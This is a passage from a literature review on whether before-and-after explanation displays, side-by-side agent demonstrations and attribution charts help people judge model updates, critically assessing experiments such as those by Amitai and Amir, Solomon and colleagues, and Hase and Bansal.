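The most direct test would randomly assign some people to see attributions from both versions and others to see attributions from the new version only. Searches of preprints posted since 2023 found no such trial, but they were too limited to rule one out. The basic argument for these displays, which Hemmat and Fatemi make, is that explaining a single model can show what it relies on now but not what the update changed. Charts of both versions do contain more information, but it is less clear that people make better judgements with it, especially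 if they mainly want to know how the new version will treat the next applicant.

The vehicle-detector experiment by Im and colleagues comes closest to testing a before-and-after display because it included a map of the difference between two models. The maps brought no reliable gain. However, the experiment presented the detectors as two alternatives rather than as one model before and after an update. No group saw the maps of just one detector, so even a large gain would not have shown what the second detector's maps added.

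A trial with the lender's charts would need at least three groups, all given the same notice of the update and the same list of decisions. One group would see nothing else, another would also see the new version's charts, and the third would see both versions' charts. Each person would then predict the new version's decisions for applicants like Ben and say whether the retraining had worked. Some of the retrainings would have to fail, because otherwise a reviewer who approved every update would judge them all correctly.

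## Experiments with side-by-side demonstrations of an agent's behaviour

In an experiment by Solomon and colleagues, some updates did fail, but participants watched recordings instead of reading charts. They saw the old and new versions of a game-playing agent side by side and decided which one to keep. They rejected harmful updates far more often when the recordings showed a situation where the two versions' scores differed most than when they showed the situation participants had just corrected.

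The choice of situation matters because two versions of an agent may act identically most of the time. A viewer who watches both cross an empty road learns nothing about what the update changed. Researchers had already looked for ways to find more revealing moments.

### Searching for disagreements

In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) developed a program that searches a simulator for situations where two agents would act differently.

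1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. At every step, the program asks what the other agent would do in the same situation.
2. If the two choose different actions, the other agent branches off and plays on alone for a few steps. The program records where it ends up, rewinds the game, and carries on with the leader.
3. After ten games, the agents swap roles, because the leader's choices determine which parts of the game the program reaches.
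4. The program ranks the branches by how much the two agents' end states differ in value.
5. It discards branches that overlap too much with others and shows the top five as short clips, with both agents on the screen.

The values in the fourth step come from the agents themselves. Each agent has a number Q for every action in every state, which is its estimate of the future reward from taking that action. Two agents may use different scales, so the program first rescales each agent's numbers to run from 0 to 1:

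Q′ = (Q − smallest Q) / (largest Q − smallest Q).

The value of a state to one agent is the Q′ of its best action there. The program adds the two agents' values to get V, which runs from 0 to 2, and the importance of a disagreement is

|V(state where the leader ends up) − V(state where the other agent ends up)|.

Suppose two driving agents disagree about whether to overtake a lorry on the left or the right, and a few seconds later both have a clear road ahead. If their end states have values of 1.6 and 1.5, the importance is only 0.1. If they disagree about whether to brake, and one ends up boxed in behind the lorry, the values might be 1.5 and 0.3, giving an importance of 1.2, and the clip would rank much higher. Amitai and Amir compare end states because two agents can each rate the other's action as poor and still end up in much the same place, and they use overtaking as an example.

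This ranking doesn't require anyone to know how good the agents really are, but it can reflect their mistakes. If neither agent has learned that a certain hazard is harmful, both will assign a high value to states that lead into it, and the clip that would have exposed the problem may not make the top five.

### Frogs and motorways

Amitai and Amir tested the method on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. They randomly assigned 74 crowd workers to see one of two kinds of summary. One group saw clips of disagreements, and the other saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier method that summarises each agent separately by picking moments when its best action has a much higher Q than its second best. Both groups had to say which of two agents played better.

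Of the three agents, the expert averaged 110,000 points, a second with the same settings but half the training averaged 50,000, and a third that was worse at detecting cars averaged 55,000. The half-trained agent and the expert are similar to one model before and after further training.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives effect sizes for the three comparisons. For answers that are either right or wrong, its measure of effect size equals the difference between the two groups' success rates.

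| Agents compared | Average scores | Gain in success rate from disagreement clips | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and poor car detector | 110,000 and 55,000 | 49 points | 0.000016 |
| Expert and half-trained agent | 110,000 and 50,000 | 49 points | 0.000017 |
| Poor car detector and half-trained agent | 55,000 and 50,000 | 24 points | 0.018 |

The first two gains are very large. The third is harder to interpret because each average came from only ten games, so it isn't certain which of the two weaker agents was really better.

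The HIGHLIGHTS group did badly, which explains part of the gap. Some of its members thought the expert was indecisive, which Amitai and Amir attribute to a single clip of the frog jumping back and forth between logs. With only five clips per agent, one odd moment can decide the viewer's opinion. An earlier check had shown that HIGHLIGHTS helped people compare Frogger agents with very different skills, so the method isn't poor in general.

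Neither confidence nor satisfaction differed reliably between the groups, although one group answered far more accurately.

The second experiment was less favourable to the method. It used three agents that drove on a motorway. One prioritised speed and a clear lane ahead, another prioritised distance from all nearby cars, and the third prioritised speed and the right-hand lane. Forty-five people saw both kinds of summary, in random order, and said which agent showed a given trait more strongly. Amitai and Amir left out the pair of agents with the most similar priorities, which would probably have been the hardest to tell apart.

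People comparing the right-lane agent with the one that kept its distance gave more correct answers with the disagreement clips than with the HIGHLIGHTS clips (p = 0.014). But most of that advantage came from one question, on which people did badly with HIGHLIGHTS because its clips of the distance-keeping agent all happened to show it in the right-hand lane. On one question about the other pair, people did somewhat worse with the disagreement clips, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.187). In some of those clips, the clear-lane agent had an empty lane and drove faster than the right-lane agent, so it seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance.

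Most participants found the two methods equally helpful. Of those with a preference, more favoured the disagreement clips for being helpful and free of irrelevant material, but more favoured the HIGHLIGHTS clips for being pleasant to watch. Amitai and Amir conclude that their method is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for conveying differences in behaviour. This conclusion is generous, because an experiment with 45 people and a few questions could miss a moderate disadvantage.

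Even the Frogger result can't be credited to the choice of situations alone, because the layout and speed of the videos also differed between the groups. The HIGHLIGHTS group watched each agent in a separate video, so they had to compare the second agent with their memory of the first, and the two videos might show entirely different parts of the game. The disagreement group saw both agents on the same screen, starting from the same point. According to the 2021 version, the researchers also slowed the disagreement videos down to make two agents easier to follow. Research on charts suggests that layout alone could have made a difference.

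### Three snapshots of one robot

Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023) removed most of this confusion in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* by putting both agents in every clip. Their agents were also closer to a before-and-after pair. They trained one robot to walk through a simulated crowd and saved its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, at three points during training. The average reward was 10.0 for the earliest snapshot, 16.5 for the middle one and 21.5 for the last.

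The robot could move at any speed in any direction, so two snapshots would almost never choose exactly the same action, and nearly every moment would count as a disagreement. Du and colleagues instead measured how far apart the actions were. At each step, they computed

(difference in the first component of the action)² + (difference in the second)² + …,

and at the end of the run they did the same for the robots' final states. They included the final states because two robots that keep zigzagging in opposite directions choose very different actions but end up in the same place. A search program then varied the movements of the ten people in the crowd to make the total as large as possible.

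Forty crowd workers took part. For comparison, Du and colleagues made clips in which the crowd moved at random.

| Task | Random crowd movements | Movements chosen by the search | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two robots | 65 of 120 (54.2%) | 114 of 120 (95.0%) | 50% |
| Rank all three robots correctly | 12 of 40 (30.0%) | 26 of 40 (65.0%) | 16.7% |

When shown random clips, people picked the better robot barely more often than chance, even though they watched both robots at once. A side-by-side layout therefore helps little if the clips show nothing informative.

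People's comments on difficulty suggest that random clips become less useful as the versions improve. About 80 per cent of those who saw random clips agreed that it was easy to tell the worst version of the robot from the middle one, but only 35 per cent agreed that it was easy to tell the middle one from the best. With the chosen clips, the figures were about 70 and 80 per cent. Two good versions behave alike in ordinary situations, so situations where they differ are harder to find.

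Du and colleagues reported no significance tests, and many of the 120 judgements came from the same people, but the gap of 41 points is too large for either fact to matter much. A bigger concern is that the experiment used only six clips of each kind for this task, so an unlucky set of random clips could account for some of the difference. The robots also had neutral labels, which kept people from favouring a version because it was newer, whereas a real before-and-after display usually tells the viewer which version is newer.

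### Deciding whether to keep an update

Participants in Solomon and colleagues' experiment knew which version was new and had helped to produce it. They first learned the rules of the board game, passed a short quiz and played three practice games. A blue ball added four points to the score and a green one added two, while a red ball subtracted two points, lava three, and every step a tenth of a point.

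In each of five rounds, the participant watched the agent play, reviewed its moves, and entered a better action wherever she disagreed. The program then offered an updated agent from a bank of six, each trained in advance with different preferences about balls and lava. From the agents close to the current one, it chose the one whose actions matched the most corrections so far. An agent could match the corrections well and still play badly on other boards.

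The researchers told participants before each comparison that an update could make the agent worse. After exclusions, 280 people remained, in four groups.

- The feedback-board group (62 people) watched the old and new versions on the board they had just corrected.
- The random-board group (76) watched both versions on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
- The high-difference group (73) watched both versions on the board where their scores differed most.
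- The control group (69) read that the agent had been updated and had to continue with the new version.

The first three groups then decided whether to keep the update. Averaged over the 18 boards, the high-difference group chose the better version more often than the feedback-board group (p = 0.003) and the random-board group (p < 0.0001). All three groups had the same side-by-side layout, so the advantage must come from the board they saw. The high-difference and random-board groups both usually saw a board other than the one they had corrected, so seeing an unfamiliar board doesn't explain the advantage by itself.

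The largest difference appeared when the update had made the agent worse overall.

| | Feedback board | High-difference board |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about updates that were harmful across all boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Correct about updates that were helpful on the feedback board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Average satisfaction with the demonstrations | 4.98 | 4.90 |
| "Helped me see how my feedback changed the agent's behavior" | 5.06 | 4.55 |

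The feedback-board group kept 58 per cent of the harmful updates. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to participants assuming that updates are improvements, which Wang and Yin also suspected of people who saw changed explanations. A simpler explanation for at least some of these mistakes is that the program picked each update to match corrections made on the feedback board, so the new version often did play better there. Participants who saw it collect more points and kept it had read the recording correctly, but the recording showed only that board.

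The assumption may still have contributed. When an update made the agent worse on the feedback board, people who watched that board were not reliably better at noticing the decline than people who watched the high-difference board, even though the feedback board showed it directly.

Neither display was best for everything. People who wanted to know whether their corrections had worked on a given board did better when they saw that board. For updates that helped across all boards, the high-difference group had only a small advantage. Solomon and colleagues suggest showing both boards, which seems sensible, but they did not test the combination.

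Overall satisfaction was similar in the three groups that saw demonstrations (4.61 in the random-board group), with no reliable differences. The feedback-board group gave higher ratings for seeing the effect of its corrections (p = 0.042). Those ratings were fair, because the demonstration replayed the moves the group had corrected, but the group also made worse decisions about the agent as a whole.

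These decisions added up over the five rounds. The final agents averaged 9.77 points in the high-difference group, 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the control group, which could not refuse a bad update. Participants then chose whether they or the agent would play one more game for a bonus. The high-difference group chose the agent most often, but the difference was significant only against the random-board group (p = 0.02), not against the feedback-board group (p = 0.068) or the control group (p = 0.078). The high-difference group was also the only one in which participants who relied on their agent had better agents than those who didn't, which suggests that those participants had some idea of when to rely on it.

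### How much weight the result can bear

Solomon and colleagues used the true score to find the high-difference board, which seriously limits the method's practical use. Anyone who can compute both versions' scores on every board can also average each version's scores to see which is better, without asking a viewer. Human judgement is most useful when there is no agreed score, as when people want different things from a self-driving car, but in those cases the designer can't choose situations this way.

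The search by Du and colleagues used only the differences in the robots' movements and still found clips that people could judge, which is encouraging. The method of Amitai and Amir also works without a true score. But the version that does better in a high-difference situation is not always better overall. Suppose an update gains one point on 17 boards and loses ten points on the eighteenth. Its average score rises by about 0.4 points, but the high-difference board shows only the loss, and most viewers would probably reject the update. Someone worried about rare disasters might be glad to have seen that board, but she would still get the wrong idea of how the new version usually performs.

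Comparisons with the control group are a poor measure of judgement because its members had no choice to make. Their "correct" rate is only how often the updates helped, which was 74 per cent of the time on the feedback board. Even the people who watched this board were not reliably more accurate (p = 0.088), so for local improvements the experiment offers only weak evidence that watching a demonstration works better than accepting every update.

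The statistical analysis also has a problem. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every observation in one group with every observation in the other and counts how often the first group's value is higher, with ties counting as half. With one observation per person, groups of 73 and 62 people give 4,526 pairs, so the test statistic can't exceed 4,526. Solomon and colleagues report 24,771. They must have entered each judgement as a separate observation, as if each came from a different person.

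Judgements by the same person are likely to resemble each other, so the true p-values are higher than the published ones, by an amount that depends on how strong the resemblance is. If the judgements had come in identical pairs, there would be half as much independent evidence, and the p-value for the overall advantage over the feedback-board group would rise from 0.003 to about 0.03.

The result for harmful updates is more reliable. The published percentages and test statistic are consistent with 56 correct judgements out of 77 in the high-difference group and 29 out of 69 in the feedback-board group, or roughly one judgement per participant. Even with half as many judgements, the 31-point gap would be more than two and a half times its standard error.

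Participants' decisions also affected which agents they compared next. A person who rejected an update kept the old agent and compared it with a different candidate in the following round, so after the first round the groups were no longer judging the same pairs. Separating helpful from harmful updates only partly solves this problem, because some harmful updates may have been easier to spot than others. Having everyone judge the same fixed set of updates would avoid it.

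Searches for later work, including 2026 work on communicating changes in an agent's policy, found no replication, but they were too narrow to rule one out. The finding so far comes from one small game with six ready-made agents, and from online participants who mostly thought they could play better than the agent. Experts who oversee a more capable system may find it harder to tell good moves from bad ones.

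### Behaviour without reasons

Demonstrations are only partial evidence about explanation displays because they show what an agent does but not why. Suppose the old version of an agent picks up a red ball and the new version walks past it. The new version may have learned that red balls reduce its score, or it may have found a shorter route that happens to miss this ball. Both would produce the same recording, so a viewer who had seen only this board could not tell whether the new version would avoid a red ball that lay on the shortest route.

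An accurate explanation could distinguish these two cases, which is the main argument for adding one. But an explanation such as an attribution can be wrong about the model even for a single case, whereas a recording shows what the agent did, though it may mislead people about how the agent usually behaves. People's success with demonstrations therefore doesn't imply that they would do as well with saliency maps or bar charts.

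In an experiment on explanations, the control group that sees only outputs would get the recordings. For the lender, the nearest equivalent is a list of both versions' decisions on a few well-chosen applicants. The results of Solomon and colleagues and Du and colleagues suggest that such a list could be very informative, so the charts would be worth including only if they helped the reviewer more than the list does. Comparing the charts with randomly chosen decisions instead would make them look better than they are.

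Picking the better version is also easier than predicting what it will do. A viewer of the high-difference board could succeed by counting the balls and choosing whichever version had scored more. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) tests prediction. People watch a robot's routes through sample environments, including ones that show how far it will go to avoid mud, and then predict its route through a new environment. Participants learn the robot's policies in two settings, one with a taxi and one with a skateboard, but they don't compare an old policy with a new one. This prediction test could still be used after a before-and-after demonstration.

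A few researchers have shown people explanations alongside an agent's behaviour. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked ten people to rank six deliberately altered agents that played a generalised form of noughts and crosses. Participants could step through the games and look at explanations, including a chart of the score an agent gave every possible move at each turn. They ranked the agents well overall but had more difficulty with agents of similar skill.

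Dodge and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's resolution, the smallest difference between agents that it lets people see. This measure would be useful for displays of updates, since many updates are small. However, their study was qualitative and can't show how much the explanations helped people beyond watching the games.

More explanation can make people's predictions worse. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, found that people given two kinds of explanation together sometimes predicted an agent's next action less accurately than every other group. The combination also required disproportionate mental effort. A before-and-after display that added reasons to both recordings would give viewers even more to take in, because they would have to follow two agents and compare two sets of reasons.

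## Experiments on explanations of a single model: usefulness and fidelity

The lender's reviewer has a set of charts for each version of the model. If she can't learn how one version behaves from its charts, she is unlikely to learn how the two versions differ by reading both sets. Experiments on single models are therefore a useful check on before-and-after displays, and researchers have run many more of them than experiments on the displays themselves.

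The inference has a weak point, because comparing two charts can show something that neither shows alone. A reviewer who couldn't predict either version's decisions might still see that the postcode bar had shrunk, though she wouldn't know how the change would affect the decision on the next applicant.

### What a prediction test measures

The usual test of understanding is the simulation task, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of it. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output after someone alters the input. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses "counterfactual simulation" for a different task, in which the person must alter a feature so that the output changes. The lender's reviewer might easily name a change that would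 get Ben approved but be unable to predict the decision for a change someone else chose.

The main risk is that an explanation reveals the answer, as the map does in Im and colleagues' example of a bird detector. Researchers avoid this by withholding explanations during the test, or by explaining only the original input and asking about the altered one.

People can also score well at predicting a model's decisions by judging the cases themselves. Suppose the lender's model is right about 90 per cent of applicants, and a reviewer who has never seen it is right about 80 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, she will match the model's decision 74 per cent of the time. If the test had equal numbers of the model's correct and incorrect decisions, she would score 50 per cent, as someone who knows nothing about the model should.

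In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed their tests to avoid both problems. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again, without being able to look anything up. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for altered cases twice, first without and then with explanations of the original cases. The two tests produced 1,103 and 1,063 responses, respectively.

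The five explanation methods included LIME, prototypes (similar cases from the data), and rules that are enough to determine the model's output. Hase and Bansal found clear benefits in very few combinations of method and task. LIME helped people predict the output of a model that used tabular data, such as the lender's, and prototypes helped in the counterfactual test. For text, none of the five methods reliably helped in the forward test. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

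All participants had more practice by the second set of predictions, which should make the explanations look more useful than they are. The failures are therefore more convincing than the few successes.

### Changing an output without being able to predict it

By the time of the test, participants in Hase and Bansal's experiment had trouble remembering what they had learned. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues tried to solve this by giving people one test case after every two training cases. They also let participants experiment with the model.

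The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right about 60 per cent of the time on this task and the models were right almost 90 per cent, so participants could not do well by relying on their own judgement. For each review, participants guessed the model's output and then had three minutes to edit the text, without changing its meaning, to lower the model's confidence or change its answer. They saw the model's confidence change as they typed. Words that had influenced the model were highlighted in the 20 training cases but not in the ten test cases.

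The study had 173 participants in seven groups of about 25. Five of the groups worked with BERT, a neural network for language. The table gives their results, counting only edits in the test cases.

| Explanation during training | Guessed BERT's output | Changed BERT's output by editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simpler model | 60.5% | 21.3% |
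| The same weights, plus lists of influential words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation reliably improved people's guesses of the output, but the lists of influential words did help them change it, by about 19 percentage points over the group without explanations (interval 11 to 27). Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few of BERT's associations without knowing how the model combines them. Inserting one word that BERT associates with genuine reviews may be enough to change an output, but predicting the output requires weighing that word against all the others.

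The other two groups worked with a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word. Those weights describe the model completely and accurately, yet people who had seen them guessed its output correctly only 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent for people who hadn't. The interval for the difference, from −2.1 to 6.7 points, is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one. The weights may also have helped people lower the model's confidence in the test cases by about three points more than people who hadn't seen them. The paper's text reports that gain as significant at the 5 per cent level, but its table of results marks it as significant only at the 10 per cent level.

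The guessing scores could understate what participants had learned by the end. Participants always guessed before they saw the explanation, so Arora and colleagues combined the guesses from training and test. The scores include the first few guesses, which participants made before they had seen much.

Model size probably matters too. Arora and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on property values in which people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight. A loan model with a dozen features would be beyond that limit.

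The most useful explanation in the table came from a simpler, linear model that the researchers trained to imitate BERT. The two models agreed on 88.2 per cent of a large set of reviews. The linear model's lists described general patterns, while LIME and integrated gradients described one review at a time. This is a fairly clear case of an approximate explanation of the whole model being more useful than attributions made from the model itself. It gives the lender a reason to consider showing how its model's overall reliance on each feature changed, alongside the charts for Ana and Ben, although the researchers did not test a change to a model in this experiment.

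Participants made between a third and a half of their edits to the 20% of words that the explanation highlighted most strongly, so they had not simply ignored the highlights.

### Image models and concepts people can alter

For images, whether explanations help depends heavily on the task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested attribution methods with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios and found that their usefulness varied widely between scenarios. *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel's doctoral thesis, describes saliency maps as good enough to reveal a bias in simple situations but ineffective in complex ones. Ribeiro and colleagues' example of wolves and huskies is a simple situation, since a viewer only has to see that the map highlights the snow.

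Fel suggests that saliency maps may fail in harder cases because they show which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not which features of those parts matter. A highlighted ear could mean that the model responds to its shape, its colour or the texture of the fur. His thesis therefore develops a method that extracts the visual concepts a model uses and estimates how important each one is.

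Another approach builds the concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that people have named, such as "plaque" or "scale" in a photograph of skin, and then bases its answer on them. The user can correct a concept with a slider and watch the answer change. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested such models with two groups in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten images each, and 104 other people played blackjack with the model's advice.

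Blackjack players who saw the concepts chose the correct move more often than players who saw only the advice (one-tailed p = 0.042). Players agreed with the model on 86.7 per cent of the moves where they altered a concept and 77.1 per cent of the others, but altering concepts did not reliably make their moves more accurate. Furby and colleagues took this as a sign that players sometimes trusted the model too much.

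Among the clinicians, the pattern reversed. They agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 65.6 per cent of cases where they altered a concept and 81.8 per cent of cases where they didn't. The model was right about 70 per cent of the images, so Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped clinicians match their trust to its accuracy. But the clinicians chose when to alter a concept, and may have done so because they already disagreed with the diagnosis. The blackjack players also had a choice, and only 23 of the 52 who had sliders used them, so neither comparison was randomised.

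Participants in these two studies did not have to predict the model's output. For a before-and-after display, the sliders are interesting mainly as a way to ask questions. A reviewer could change Ben's postcode and see how both versions' outputs change, instead of inferring the answer from a bar.

### Counterfactuals in 2026

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues note in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* that people consistently report understanding a model better when given counterfactuals, but only some experiments find that they do better on objective tests.

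Their own experiment, with 236 participants, compared three explanations of an AI that predicted house prices. The first gave each feature an importance score. The second was an ordinary counterfactual, which names a single set of changed feature values. The third gave a range of values for each feature, on the theory that a range conveys more about the model than a single value. A control group saw the AI's predicted price without an explanation.

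In the first part, participants saw the AI's price and estimated the true one. Those who saw ranges were closer to the true price than the control group (p < 0.05), but the other explanations brought no reliable gain. Röber and colleagues call the improvement with ranges a gain in model understanding, but a person could have achieved it by staying closer to the AI's price. Later in the experiment, people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI.

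The second part was a better test of understanding. Participants saw new houses without the AI's price or any explanation, and predicted what price it would give. No type of explanation made a reliable difference. Röber and colleagues describe this as limited transfer of understanding, which is fair but hard to reconcile with their claim that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations. The differences between the three types were not significant either.

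People who had seen ranges were also more willing to let the AI set the price in the third part. That difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features, because every group then relied on the AI most of the time.

Interactive explanations improved understanding in some earlier experiments, perhaps because people learn more when they can explore, but people who can explore usually also see more information. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*. They gave 64 engineering and technical students half an hour with a classifier whose features were named only by letters, so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Everyone could generate as many sets of counterfactuals as they liked. One group used fixed settings, another had settings that the program changed at random,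 and a third could choose which features the counterfactuals should alter.

| | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| "I understand how the application's algorithm works" (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

Control over the settings did not improve objective understanding. People with fixed settings scored about the same as people who could change the settings, but thought they understood the algorithm better. Kölmel and colleagues think this may be an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands a complicated thing. On this account, people with fixed settings had less chance to discover what they didn't know because they had less to do.

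All participants had access to the same information, but those who controlled their settings selected cases and generated counterfactuals about twice as often as those with fixed settings. They still learned no more. The study had no group without explanations, so the high scores don't show that counterfactuals helped. The total scores are also safer to use than their breakdown, which contains an error somewhere, because participants averaged up to 2.45 on a measure for which the paper lists only two questions.

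### What happens when explanations are wrong

All these experiments used the explanations as the methods produced them. A few researchers have instead deliberately varied the quality of the explanations, which is the most direct way to test whether people can tell the difference.

In *How Model Accuracy and Explanation Fidelity Influence User Trust* (2019), Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert varied a classifier's accuracy and how truthfully its explanations represented it. Accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. Faithful explanations did not persuade people to trust a bad classifier, and nonsensical explanations could lower trust. The trust people reported did not match the trust they showed in their behaviour.

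The drop in trust does not show that people can detect low fidelity, because a nonsensical explanation is implausible as well as untrue, and readers can see that it is implausible without knowing anything about the model. If the lender's chart attributed a refusal to the applicant's shoe size, the reviewer would object. She would have no grounds to object to a false but sensible reason, such as debts when the model had used postcode. After a failed repair, the dangerous display would be one that looks sensible, so people's reactions to nonsense offer little reassurance about it.

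Plausible errors may also do lasting damage. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2024), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues studied 160 people who worked with an AI and sometimes received incorrect explanations for correct advice. Incorrect explanations lowered the joint performance of the person and the AI. They also left people worse at the task once they no longer had the AI's help, because people had picked up flawed reasoning from the explanations. Since the advice was correct, checking whether people followed it would not have revealed this harm.

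In that experiment, an incorrect explanation is one that teaches the wrong way to do the task, which is slightly different from one that misrepresents the model. For example, a faithful explanation of the old version of the lender's model would show that postcode counted heavily, and a trainee who took this as a lesson in lending would learn something false about borrowers. An explanation that replaced postcode with debts would misrepresent the model but teach the trainee better habits. Trials of faithful and unfaithful displays would therefore need to measure separately what people learned about the model and what they learned about the task.

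### Reading too much into an explanation

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can leave people with false beliefs. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The study used logistic regression and decision trees, which are simple enough to explain accurately, so any mistake had to come from the reader.

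Participants saw four kinds of explanation, each for a model that predicted the risk of a different disease. For each explanation, they judged one statement that it gave enough information to assess and one that it did not. For example, a chart of feature importance shows how much insulin matters to a model overall, but not whether a higher insulin level raises or lowers the predicted risk. The correct answer to a statement about whether it raises or lowers the risk would be "cannot infer from the explanation".

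| Explanation | Correct on what it settled |
|---|---|
| Map of how two features affect the prediction | 85% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| Diagram or formula of the whole model | 50% |

People did much worse on statements that couldn't be judged true or false from the explanations. They did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39 per cent gave the right answer. Choosing at random between "true", "false" and "cannot infer" would be right a third of the time. The two explanations that people understood best were also among those from which they most often drew unsupported conclusions. People who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident in their answers than people who recognised that they couldn't draw one.

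Some of these errors may come from the test. People taking a quiz tend to assume that each question has a definite answer, and may avoid "cannot infer" for that reason. The confidence ratings are harder to explain this way.

The bar charts in a before-and-after display can lead to the same kind of error. The drop in Ana's postcode bar describes only Ana's case, but a reviewer could easily conclude that postcode now matters less for everybody, that the new version is fairer, or that moving house would no longer affect an application. The chart supports none of these conclusions, although the first happens to be true in the lender's example. Xuan and colleagues propose stating an explanation's limits explicitly and adding other explanations that fill the gaps. A designer could state under the postcode bar what it doesn't show, but Xuan and colleagues did not test whether such a statement would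 work.

### Barely reading it

Other people spend too little time reading explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to study trust but ended up investigating how briefly people had looked at the explanations. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants made an initial prediction, saw an AI's suggestion, and made a final prediction. Most participants also saw an explanation, presented as highlighted data, a bar chart or text.

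Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8 per cent of cases. To check whether people were reading, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong answer. Of the people shown that explanation, 87 per cent didn't follow the instruction. The researchers now think they hid it too well. It also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to keep reading. The 87 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how many people ignore explanations in general, but it does show that most of them didn't read that one through.

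The timing data are more informative. People took about 1.9 times as long over the final choice with highlighted data, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text, compared with people who saw no explanation. People took a little over half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed.

That is a particular problem for before-and-after displays, because attribution charts add the most when the two versions give the same decision for different reasons, as they do for Ana. If the reviewer also agrees with that decision, she has the least motive to study the charts, even though she could learn something from them that she couldn't learn from the decisions alone.

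Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for those that took more than 20 seconds, presumably because people spent longer on the difficult students. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent to 72.3 per cent after people saw the AI's suggestions. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73 per cent, so people would have done slightly better by copying every suggestion without reading the explanation. Ignoring the explanation can therefore be sensible for someone who only wants the right answer, but not for the lender's reviewer, whose job is to judge the model.

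### Understanding a model and deciding well with its help

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations that people like, or can use to predict a model, also help them make better decisions. They compared an artificial task, in which people predicted the AI's decision from its explanation, with a real one, in which people made the decision themselves with the AI's help. Results on the artificial task did not predict results on the real one, as Spillner and colleagues also report. Ratings of trust and preference did not predict performance on the real task either.

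An explanation can also improve people's decisions without improving their understanding of the model. In the house-price experiment, people made better estimates with the AI's help when they saw ranges, but they could not predict the AI's prices any better. A loan officer who uses the model every day mainly needs good decisions, while the reviewer, who has to say whether the retraining worked, needs to understand what the model does.

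Most of the pooled evidence concerns decision-makers like the loan officer. The survey by Rong and colleagues is a useful overview of what researchers have measured, but it does not combine the results into an average effect. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) calculated average effects in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. People who had an AI's predictions and explanations performed better than people who worked alone. When the comparison group also had the AI's predictions, the explanations made no measurable difference.

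Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI's help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.07 to 0.39). Losses were typical in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks had better results. Whether the AI explained its output made no reliable difference to the combined performance.

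Such averages can hide explanations that work well in particular settings, as LIME did with tabular data in Hase and Bansal's tests. They also combine many kinds of explanation, some of which may have had low fidelity. But a lender that expects attribution charts to improve its loan officers' decisions is expecting more than the average result supports, and should want evidence from its own officers first.

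The simulation experiments are more relevant to the reviewer's job. Participants studied one model at a time, often with practice and immediate feedback, and seldom became better at predicting it. The reviewer would have to follow two models, perhaps with a single chart of each. She would probably do best with a narrower question than "How does this model work?", such as "Does postcode still affect the decision?", because participants did learn a few useful associations, even from explanations that left them unable to predict the output.

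## Written explanations by language models, and tests with machine observers

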